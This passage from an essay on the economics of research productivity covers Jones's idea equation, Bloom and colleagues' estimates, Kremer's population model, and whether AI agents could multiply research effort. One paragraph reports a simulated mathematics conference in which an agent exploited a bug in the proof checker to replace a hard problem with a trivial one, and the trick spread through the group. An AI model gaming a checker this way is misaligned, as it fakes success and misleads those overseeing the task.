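*A* can grow at a steady rate only if the right-hand side stays constant. Research effort must therefore grow just fast enough to make up for the fall in *A*⁻ᵝ, which means that *S* rises in proportion to *A*ᵝ. Turning this around gives the long-run rule:

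*A* ∝ *S*^(1/β)

The growth rate of productivity therefore equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. If research effort grows by 4.5 percent a year and β is 3, productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year.

The equation also has an exact solution that doesn't assume steady growth. Each year of one researcher's work adds the same amount to *A*ᵝ, so productivity depends on all the research people have ever done. Present research effort is a good guide to that total only if it has been growing steadily.

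### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of whatever researchers were trying to improve by the number of researchers. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers. If such a worker earns $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 100 researchers, even if it spends half the money on equipment.

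Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 6.8 percent a year. They found that it also fell by several percent a year for most of the crops and medical treatments they studied, and in more than 85 percent of the publicly traded firms they sampled.

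Bloom and colleagues found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity across the economy had fallen 41-fold. Because the fall is economy-wide, it can't be explained by individual technologies running into limits while new ones keep up overall growth, as when electricity followed steam. Most of the fall reflects the increase in research effort, since growth itself slowed by less than half. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

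Bloom and colleagues estimated β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity, about 5 percent, by the yearly growth in productivity, about 1.5 percent. Their estimate for the whole economy was 3.4 in the 2017 version of the paper and 3.1 in the version published in 2020. The estimate already includes any effect of researchers duplicating each other's work, so the long-run rule needs no separate correction for it.

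For chips, β is only about 0.2. Research productivity fell quickly because chipmakers kept adding researchers. But doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 is a gain of about 3 million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, for an 18-fold increase in research effort. The idea equation therefore allows gains of this size in a single technology, but it gives much less reason to expect them across the whole economy.

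### Doubts about the measure

Measuring progress in percentages makes it look harder as people get richer. Suppose 100 researchers add $500 to everyone's yearly income each year. That is 10 percent growth when income is $5,000 and 1 percent when it is $50,000, so research productivity measured this way falls tenfold even though the researchers still add the same $500. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

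The objection is fair about the word "ideas". But a gain of several orders of magnitude comes from repeated multiplication, so percentage growth is the relevant measure. If each researcher added a constant dollar amount, β would be 1, so an estimate of about 3 means that each researcher's contribution is shrinking even in absolute terms.

The chip result depends partly on which companies are included. According to the blog Nintil, including Intel lowers the estimate drastically, which could mean that Intel got worse at research while others did not. The figure for the whole economy counts only American research, although Americans use discoveries from all over the world. Productivity can also change for reasons unrelated to research, for example if workers move from badly run firms to better ones.

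In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a more fundamental objection. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues instead counted patents, using records of all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose over the period. They fell among publicly traded companies, but those companies' share of all patents was also shrinking. A 1 percent increase in a firm's research spending yielded about 0.26 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48 percent more by the 2010s. Doubling research spending would yield about 20 percent more patents at the earlier rate and 39 percent more at the later one. The link between a firm's patents and its growth didn't weaken either. The part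 of growth not explained by patents or workforce size did decline.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and Fort and colleagues note that other kinds of ideas could matter more and be getting scarcer. Their estimates also don't prove that extra research caused the extra patents. They suggest that firms may now benefit less from other firms' ideas. That would reduce the kind of sharing that makes ideas so valuable in Romer's theory.

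A study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), similarly found that returns to research had risen sharply. It also found that new technology becomes obsolete faster. If a company spends $10 million on a better battery and a rival overtakes it two years later, the research may have paid off well for the company but added only two years of progress for everyone else.

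These studies give good reason to doubt that researchers have become worse at finding ideas. They give less reason to change how large a gain we expect from more research, because Fort and colleagues find the same gap between rising research and flat growth in their data. If regulation or weak competition caused the gap, removing the cause could make research much more productive, and a β of 3.1 would be too pessimistic.

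### What tenfold growth would take

With β at 3.1, and output per person proportional to *A*, the long-run rule gives the following.

| Gain in output per person | Research effort needed |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.6 times |
| 10 times | 1,260 times |
| 100 times | 1.6 million times |

The world has roughly 10 million full-time researchers. Having 1,260 times as many would take more people than are now alive, and a hundredfold gain would take 16 trillion researchers.

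If the population were a thousand times larger and the same share of people worked in research, output per person would be about 9 times as high and total output about 9,000 times as high. Nearly all of the increase in the total comes from having more people. The calculation also assumes that 8 trillion people wouldn't run short of land.

The figures are sensitive to β. Roodman re-estimated it at 4.0 after adjusting research spending for consumer prices instead of researchers' pay, and at that value a tenfold gain takes 10,000 times the spending. But more productive people also buy more machines, which raises their output further. In a standard growth model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, output per person rises as *A*^1.5. With the earlier β, a tenfold gain then takes about 120 times the research effort and a hundredfold gain about 14,000 times, while the thousandfold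 larger population has about 28 times the output per person.

Better organisation of research has the same effect in the equation as more researchers. Engelbart's fictional Joe thought the right equipment could make a team ten times as effective. If every research team in the world achieved this, productivity would at first grow ten times as fast, perhaps by 14 percent a year instead of 1.4. But growth would slow again as discoveries got harder, and in the long run *A* would be only about 2.1 times as high as it would otherwise be. To multiply *A* by a hundred, a new form of organisation would have to make researchers 1.6 million times as effective, or lower β.

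### The rule and the historical record

World population has grown about 2,000-fold since 10,000 BCE. If the research share stayed constant, the rule predicts that output per person grew about 12-fold, or about 40-fold with the extra machines. It actually grew about 32-fold. That is surprisingly close for a rule estimated from 85 years of American data, but the rule gets the timing badly wrong. The following predictions leave out the extra machines.

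| Period | Growth in population | Predicted gain per person | Estimated gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1800 | 225 times | 5.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 1800 to 2000 | 7 times | 1.9 times | 8.5 times |

The shortfall after 1800 is fairly easy to explain, because hardly anyone did research for a living in 1800 and research effort then grew much faster than population. To produce the actual gain, the share of people in research would have had to rise about 110-fold, or 12-fold after allowing for the machines.

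Before 1800, people mostly used better technology to feed more people. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman describes how new insights about growing wheat or raising sheep led to larger populations, until the pattern reversed in the last century or so. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the older pattern across preindustrial countries and found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no clear effect on income per person.

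### Kremer's model

Kremer combined this pattern with non-rival ideas. In his model, people share a fixed amount of land, so output is:

*Y* = *Ap*ᵃ

Here *p* is population and *a* is less than 1, because each extra person has less land to work with. When income rises above a certain level, population grows until income falls back to that level. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is *gp*, where *g* is a constant. Together these assumptions give:

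growth rate of population = *gp*/(1 − *a*)

In this model, a population twice as large grows twice as fast. More people produce more inventions, which feed a still larger population, which invents even more. Total output can rise without limit, but income per person stays the same.

The record fits the equation quite well until recently. In Kremer's data, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE and growing by 0.0045 percent a year, 170 million in the year 1 and growing by 0.056 percent, and 3 billion in 1960 and growing by 2 percent. In the simplest of his regressions, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. By that estimate, today's population of 8 billion should be growing by about 4 percent a year, but the actual rate is about 1 percent. Kremer anticipated a slowdown in a fuller version of the model, where population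 can't adjust instantly, so income gradually rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children.

The modern estimate of β doesn't fit the earlier acceleration in population growth. If discoveries get harder at the rate β, the growth rate of population in Kremer's model is proportional to *p* to the power of 1 − β(1 − *a*), where 1 − *a* is land's share of output. Kremer considered one third a generous estimate of that share. With that share and a β of 3.1, the exponent is almost zero, so population should have grown at a nearly constant rate throughout history. Instead, the growth rate rose more than 400-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1960. A land share of one tenth would allow some acceleration, but less than Kremer found.

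Models of the very long run therefore use much lower values of β. Kremer showed that a β of 0.6 could match both the ancient and the modern record, if larger populations also make each person slightly more inventive. Jones used 0.5 to simulate history since 25,000 BCE, according to Roodman. With Kremer's values, a thousandfold larger population eventually has a million times the productivity, compared with only 9 times under Bloom and colleagues' estimate.

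Much of this discrepancy arises because the two estimates use different inputs. In Kremer's calculation, 1 percent yearly growth in population produces 2 percent yearly growth in productivity. Bloom and colleagues attribute a somewhat lower growth rate to research effort that grew by more than 4 percent a year. Research effort grew that fast mostly because a larger share of people and money went into it. That share can't rise forever, so Kremer's calculation probably overstates the effect of population.

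β could also have been genuinely lower in the past. Farmers and toolmakers made discoveries in the course of their ordinary work, and writing and trade later let more people learn of each discovery. Research in a field can also get easier before it gets harder. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in two categories of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell. A single β is probably too simple for 12,000 years of history.

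### Was growth really accelerating?

In Roodman's fit, growth accelerates less sharply than in Kremer's. He explains the acceleration with a model in which people reinvest output in machines, skills, children and technology. Output growth can then keep accelerating even as research gets harder, because a richer world can pay for more research. With the values in his main example, constant output is unstable for any β below 10.

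The model can also produce lasting stagnation. In one pair of simulations, Roodman started every input except population at either 0.03117 or 0.03107, on a scale where population started at 1. The economy with the slightly higher value exploded around 1800, while the other stayed poor forever. These simulations are only illustrations, but they show why a model's good fit to the past may be little evidence of how inevitable that past was.

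In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) rejected the claim that growth rates were roughly proportional to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. He argued that Kremer's regressions show only that population growth has sped up, which was already known. He also gathered studies of early populations based on radiocarbon dates. They suggest that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions, which looks more like a series of episodes than one smooth process.

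In the discussion below the post, Garfinkel said that if growth didn't follow the smooth curve, it was most likely messy and hard to describe within each era, with a rough upper limit on how fast the population could grow. He thought human evolution and changes in climate probably explained most of the variation in population before farming.

Roodman replied there that any positive effect of size on the growth rate is enough to make the curve explode, so growth doesn't have to be proportional to output. He also defended Kremer for checking whether the errors in his regressions looked random, a test that a badly wrong model would probably fail. But he agreed that growth may have come in episodes. When he fitted his own model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 percent chance to an economy as large as that of 1820. He admitted that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may be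 no more informative than verbal argument.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the historical record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth, which seems about right. Growth was certainly much slower when the world had millions of people than when it had billions. But the early estimates are too poor to show what happened in between, and a curve fitted to one world's history can't show that the larger population caused the faster growth.

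### Regions cut off by rising seas

Comparing modern countries doesn't settle the question of cause either, because they share ideas. Kremer notes that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use technologies from at least as many inventors. He needed populations that couldn't learn from one another.

Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice at the end of the ice age raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. Kremer assumed that these regions started with similar technology and a similar number of people per square kilometre, so the larger ones had more potential inventors. He then compared the regions as they were in about 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact.

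| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer's ranking of four inhabited regions by technology matches their ranking by land area, from the Old World down to Tasmania. If land area had no connection with technology, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24. Flinders Island was smaller still, at about 680 square kilometres by Kremer's figure, and its people died out some 4,000 years after losing contact.

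The Old World had 11 times as much land as Australia and supported about 190 times as many people per square kilometre. That is a gain of more than two orders of magnitude in the average food produced per unit of land, but in Kremer's model there is no gain per person.

This is the best evidence that more minds produced more technology, but it covers only a few regions, and they differed in more than population. A larger continent also has more kinds of wild plants and animals that people can domesticate. Australia had few of these, and much of it is desert. Tasmania's ranking is also less certain than it seemed in 1993, because archaeologists have disputed whether its technology became simpler after the seas rose.

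The numbers don't fit especially well either. When Kremer chose *g* to match the Old World's density, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density. The *g* he needed was also about six times the value from his simplest regression on world population. He suggested several possible causes, including differences in land quality and errors in the estimate for 10,000 BCE. The comparison is decent evidence that population matters, but poor evidence for the size of its effect.

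### What a falling population would do

If more people lead to more ideas, fewer people should lead to fewer. According to Roodman, the average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and many countries are already well below that.

Jones's equation implies that productivity can grow at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. With a constant number of researchers, each year's work adds the same amount to *A*ᵝ, so productivity grows by a smaller percentage each year. If the number of researchers shrinks at a steady rate, the total research ever done is finite, so productivity approaches a ceiling.

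Suppose research effort has been growing by 4.3 percent a year for a long time, as it has in the United States since the 1930s. All past research then adds up to only about 23 years of work at the present level. With β at 3.1, and output per person proportional to *A*, the future looks like this:

| Research effort from now on | Time to double output per person | Time to multiply it by ten |
|---|---|---|
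| Grows 4.3 percent a year | 50 years | 170 years |
| Stays constant | 180 years | 29,000 years |
| Shrinks 1 percent a year | Never | Never |

In the last case, output per person would never exceed about 1.7 times its present level. Total output would peak and then shrink with the population. In Kremer's model, the population also eventually approaches zero if rich people keep having too few children to replace themselves.

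So far, slower population growth has not had this effect. Since the 1820s, US population growth has fallen from 2.9 to 0.7 percent a year, while output per person has kept growing by about 1.7 percent a year. Americans have used ideas from a growing world population and put a larger share of their people into research.

Other countries could do the same. Only about one person in 800 worldwide is a full-time researcher, and many talented people never get the education to become one. A tenfold increase in the share of people who do research would offset a 90 percent fall in population. But if population stayed constant, the long-run rule implies that the same increase would only about double output per person. Such an increase could happen only two or three times before everyone was a researcher. AI systems that do research could add to *S* without population growth.

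## AI agents as members of the group

An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that can search, run code and use other tools over many steps without a person directing each one. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than 20 years, but once a company has one agent that can do a piece of research, it can run a thousand copies by paying for a thousand times as much computing. The number of researchers at work then depends on the supply of chips and electricity rather than on births.

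Andy Williams's design for GCI already relies on this, since it gives each person software agents that answer questions on their behalf.

### Minds that people can copy

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists six advantages that grow as digital minds get more computing power. Digital minds can take in and produce information faster, think faster, and hold more in memory. They can also move to a better computer, share what they learn at high speed, and run as exact copies.

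If a hospital could copy a surgeon like this, the copy would have all her training and experience on its first day. Identical agents can also learn from one another without talking, because engineers can average the changes that learning makes to each copy and give the result to all of them. Genewein and colleagues note, however, that a record of someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make good ones.

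Exact copying also removes the variation that lets some learners surpass the expert in Henrich's equation. Improvements therefore have to come from other sources, such as further training or differences in what each copy has worked on.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this with the same formula that limits the averaging of human guesses. If the answers of any two agents have a correlation of *r*, a team of *n* agents is worth this many independent ones:

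*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In one experiment, up to 30 copies of a small language model answered questions, read one another's answers and revised their own twice. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed so closely before discussion (a correlation of about 0.97) that 30 of them gave no more variety than one. On mathematical word problems, 30 copies gave as much variety as about six independent copies when each revised alone, but only as much as 1.8 after they debated.

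Looking at a problem a second time raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, while debating instead of revising alone changed it by at most 3 points. Most of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from the second look.

A group doesn't need variety when its members are all right, as when thirty mathematicians say that 7 × 8 is 56. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also checked whether the copies were wrong on the same questions, and found a similar ceiling. They mostly used models far weaker than today's best, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Of the changes they tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling, which suggests that someone who wants a second opinion should ask a different model.

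### A bar set by organisations

Genewein and colleagues use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median person at most mental tasks. An ASI (artificial superintelligence) would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It would have to do this in virtually every field. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they can't win by building an ASI first.

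This definition is useful because it compares a machine with a group, but the group's work is small relative to the world's research effort. Ten years of work by 30,000 experts is 300,000 person-years, which the world's roughly 10 million researchers complete in about 11 days. One system that just met the bar would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would add only modestly to the world's total research effort. A very large gain would require many such systems, or one far above the bar.

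Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing, new kinds of algorithm, AI that improves AI, and large collectives of agents. The agents in a collective might form an automated company, trade in a market where prices coordinate them, or work under central direction. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to all 100,000 employees of a company, whereas a human one can't and needs layers of managers.

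In Becker and Murphy's terms, this would lower the cost of coordination, which could allow much larger teams and more specialisation. However, Genewein and colleagues say that groups of agents now gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial. An agent told to act as a lawyer usually has the same training as one told to act as an accountant. It is an open question whether a group of near-identical agents can gain as much from dividing work as people do.

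They list seven things that could slow or stop progress:

- Developers may run out of good training data, although AI systems can generate more through simulation and practice.
- The money, chips and energy required may grow faster than anyone can supply them.
- Large neural networks, trained roughly as they are now, may never reach AGI.
- AI research may get harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries.
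- Systems that learn from human ideas may be unable to form new concepts from raw observations.
- Developers may not find a fast, reliable way to test general abilities beyond the human level.
- Governments or companies may slow development deliberately, for example after an accident.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the testing problem with a simulated mathematics conference where agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, since agents that share everything they learn can spread a bad method as fast as a good one. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

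### Ten billion times the computing

Effective computing is the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as many calculations for the same result doubles effective computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25-fold annual growth in effective computing, which they round down to tenfold.

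If all three trends continued for another decade, effective computing would grow by a factor of 10¹⁰, or ten billion. Ten billion agents could then run for every one that can run today, and that is more than the number of people alive.

The long-run rule for ideas says that productivity rises in proportion to research effort raised to the power 1/β. If research effort also grew ten-billion-fold, and β were 3.1 as in the American data, the gain in productivity would be:

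(10¹⁰)^(1/3.1) ≈ 1,700

That is more than three orders of magnitude per person. If output rose by the same factor, average output per person would go from about $26,000 a year to about $44 million.

This is an upper illustration and not a forecast. It depends heavily on how long the trends last, as the table shows.

| Growth in effective computing | What it assumes | Long-run gain per person |
|---|---|---|
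| 10 billion times | All three trends last ten years | 1,700 times |
| 1 million times | Hardware and algorithms improve for ten years, but spending doesn't grow | About 90 times |
| 1,000 times | All three trends last three years | 9 times |

People still do most research, but the calculation also treats today's research effort as if agents did all of it. If agents now do as much research as 10,000 of the world's 10 million researchers, multiplying the number of agents by ten billion multiplies total effort by only ten million, and the gain falls to a factor of about 180.

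Another assumption is that all the extra computing goes to research and that each agent needs no more computing than agents do today. But companies will also use a lot of it to serve customers, and Genewein and colleagues point out that more capable systems may need much more computing. Research also takes more than thought. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years will take at least that long, even with a billion agents.

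The estimate of β comes from a period when American research effort grew 23-fold, so applying it to a ten-billion-fold increase goes almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the data. Doing so also assumes that billions of agents would duplicate one another's work no more than American researchers did, which seems optimistic if the agents are copies of a few models.

The full gain would also arrive late. If research effort grew tenfold each year for a decade, the exact solution of the idea equation gives a gain of about 470-fold by the end of the decade. Effort would have to stay at its new level for about another 23 years before the gain reached 1,700-fold. The calculation leaves out the extra machines that more productive people can buy, which would make the gain larger. But this omission matters much less if agents run short of experiments to learn from.

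### What teams of agents gain now

Google researchers Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They used nine models and six sets of tasks, and gave teams and single agents about the same total amount of computing.

Teams did best at financial analysis. With one agent coordinating the rest, they scored 63 percent on average, 1.8 times the 35 percent that a single agent scored with the same amount of computing. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations.

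In a planning game where players craft objects, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs added messages but hardly any useful work.

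Across all tests, teams scored 0.3 percent lower than single agents on average. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time on its own. The tests could not have shown a gain of several orders of magnitude, because scores were capped at 100 percent. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now about a year old and were not trained specifically to work in these teams.

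In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all running the same model. They share files and a message board, and training rewards every agent equally for the group's result. The agents became more helpful, whereas a human team paid this way might have trouble with slackers. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent.

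On a set of difficult mathematical proofs, the full organisation scored 39 percent, 1.6 times a single agent's 24 percent. But the organisation also used more computing. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent think long enough to produce as much text as the organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's average gain across the benchmarks. The organisation therefore offered almost no gain per unit of computing. Its clearest advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

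Agents also spent more of their working time on coordination as the group grew, from 12 percent with one specialist to 30 percent with eight. The amount of code grew as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one, and each wrote less than a third as much as a specialist working alone. On open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, so eight wrote about four times as much as one.

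Cities show the opposite pattern, with an exponent above 1. If 0.41 held at any size, a hundredfold increase in code would take about 75,000 specialists, but this is a long way to extrapolate from eight. Zarov and colleagues also point out that leaving the chief executive out of the count may explain part of the low exponent. Lines of code are also a poor measure of what the code is worth.

Other recent studies also find that gains fade as teams grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) found that adding copies of one model often did not improve results, and attributed the losses mainly to coordination.

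Much larger groups are possible. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that made its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much the result depended on having 10,000 agents instead of 100.

One reason for the small advantage of teams may be that a single model can already imitate a group. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models were much more likely to ask themselves questions, switch perspective and disagree with what they had just written. The share of answers that posed and then resolved questions was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models, than for its ordinary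 counterpart.

When the researchers rewarded small models only for correct, properly formatted answers, the models used this conversational style more. Models first trained on conversations also improved faster than models first trained on monologues, at least early in the reward training. The results fit the thesis of Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas that intelligence grows through social organisation, and two of the three also co-wrote this study.

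However, the researchers used another language model to identify the voices, and a person thinking alone can also write "wait, that's wrong". Arguing with yourself may be valuable without being collective in any useful sense. If the interpretation is right, there is also less reason to expect a large further gain from adding agents, because each one already has some of the benefit.

### More output and more value

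Agents can already increase the amount of work people produce, but the extra work isn't always worth much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double productivity within a year and measured it by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted.

The company reached the target in the tenth month. He and colleagues compared the output of 802 developers before and after they began using AI. Output rose by about 12 percent at first, and the increase grew as the developers kept using the tools. Their changes were also larger than before, so they had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

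That is a twofold gain per developer, at a company that gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools. But each reviewer also had to handle about twice as many changes. Automated reviews became more common than human ones, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later undid stayed flat, although some problems in code take years to appear.

An economist told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers to measure how much of this speedup reaches users. With the latest AI tools, developers saved 2.8 times as many batches of code changes, but started only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total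 app use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the human steps between writing code and shipping it. Someone still has to decide what to build and find out whether it works. Flat usage suggests that much of the extra code has so far added little that people want. It doesn't prove that the new apps are worthless, because a better app can replace a worse one without anyone spending more time on their phone.

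Mathematics may partly avoid this problem, because a computer can check some proofs. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

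A Lean proof is very strong evidence that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it doesn't show that the formal statement means what its author intended, or that anyone needed the result. One mathematician spending a week on each manuscript would take about 14 years to read them all. The manuscripts could turn out to add a lot to knowledge, but counting them is as poor a way to measure that as counting the papers a university publishes.

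Research with no automatic checker is a harder test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have since appeared. Still, these two cases suggest that an agent can be good at carrying out experiments before it is good at deciding which are worth doing or what they show.

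### Whether growth could become explosive

In Kremer's model, inventions made it possible to feed more people, who produced more inventions, until richer people began to have fewer children. AI could restore this loop, because people can spend extra income on computers that run more AI workers and researchers.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines what would happen to economic growth if AI could replace people in nearly all work. An economy could then build labour the same way it builds machines. Doubling both would double output, and the extra AI researchers would also find ideas that raise it further. Growth could be about ten times as fast as it is now, or around 30 percent a year. At that rate, output would grow a hundredfold in about 18 years.

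Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. That seems reasonable, but the argument for explosive growth depends on AI doing whole jobs. If an AI does 80 percent of a job and leaves the rest to a person, it can be very useful, but the number of workers is still limited.

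A narrower loop needs only AI research. Ord describes models where *A* is the efficiency of AI systems, and research effort is the amount of computing, *C*, times that efficiency. Putting this into the idea equation, and leaving out duplicated work, gives:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *C* × *A*^(1 − β)

With a fixed amount of computing, progress speeds up if β is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 41 percent. If β is 1.5, each doubling lowers it by 29 percent. If some work is duplicated, β has to be further below 1 for progress to speed up.

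The economy-wide estimate of 3.1 would rule out an explosion, while the estimate of 0.2 for computer chips would allow one. Neither settles the question, because neither is an estimate for AI efficiency.

Each round of improvement also takes time, because developers have to design, train and test the new system. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round doubles efficiency and takes six months, efficiency grows about a thousandfold in five years, but the growth rate stays the same. For efficiency to become infinite in a finite time, the generation time would have to approach zero rapidly. Since some steps can't be shortened indefinitely, Ord expects any period of accelerating growth to end when the generation time stops falling.

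Growth could still be extremely fast without becoming infinite. But a thousandfold gain in AI efficiency doesn't imply a thousandfold gain in wealth. Even if it multiplied the world's research effort by a thousand, people would become only about nine times as productive under the long-run rule.

Genewein and colleagues say that AI already speeds up AI research to some degree, for example by writing code, but that it is unclear whether this feedback loop will strengthen or die out. AI can speed up a company's research without the loop sustaining itself. If AI made researchers 50 percent faster this year, their work would keep accelerating only if next year's AI improved enough to offset harder problems and slow experiments.

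### The shared stock of human knowledge

AI could also reduce what people contribute to the group. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar modelled this in 2026, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) summarises and criticises their model. When a doctor works through a difficult case, she helps her patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. If an AI gives her the diagnosis, the patient still benefits, but the profession may learn nothing.

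In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, general knowledge is a stock, like the books in a library, that needs new contributions to replace yearly losses. If more accurate AI leads people to make less effort, contributions fall and the stock shrinks. The AI's advice then gets worse, because it draws on the same stock, and people also know less of what they need to interpret it.

In the model, a collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply as AI gets more accurate. In that case, society can be better off with less accurate AI. If professional pride, curiosity or rules keep people working things out for themselves, the stock can remain large.

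The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites, in which case the knowledge still exists but fewer people can find it.

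If a fall of a quarter were permanent and nothing else changed, the stock would eventually shrink by a quarter rather than collapse. With a loss rate of 1 percent a year, half of that decline would take about 70 years. A much larger loss would require the feedback in the model, and nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI accuracy in the form the model uses.

Kallel and El Louadi's best objection is to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. A correct new theorem with a published proof adds to general knowledge whether a person or a program found it. They also point out that people may use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems and share what they learn. Studies of customer support and professional writing show that AI saves time, but they don't show how this affects general knowledge.

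They recommend better ways to collect and check human knowledge instead of making AI less accurate. This seems like the better remedy because no one has to accept worse advice. For example, when a programmer solves a problem in a private chat, the software could offer to publish the tested solution where other people and agents can find it.

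## Bottlenecks and upper limits

AI agents could make some kinds of work almost free, but most products also need things that agents can't supply. A bakery with unlimited free flour can't bake more bread than fits in its ovens. Economists call a scarce input like the ovens a weak link, because it limits total output. A weak link matters less if the bakery can work around it, for example by selling uncooked dough.

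### The weak-link formula

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If flour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to ovens, a bakery will use about σ percent more flour per oven. When σ is below one, this increase is smaller than the fall in price, so flour's share of total spending falls.

The constant-elasticity production function combines two inputs in this way:

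*Y* = [*aX*^((σ − 1)/σ) + *bZ*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

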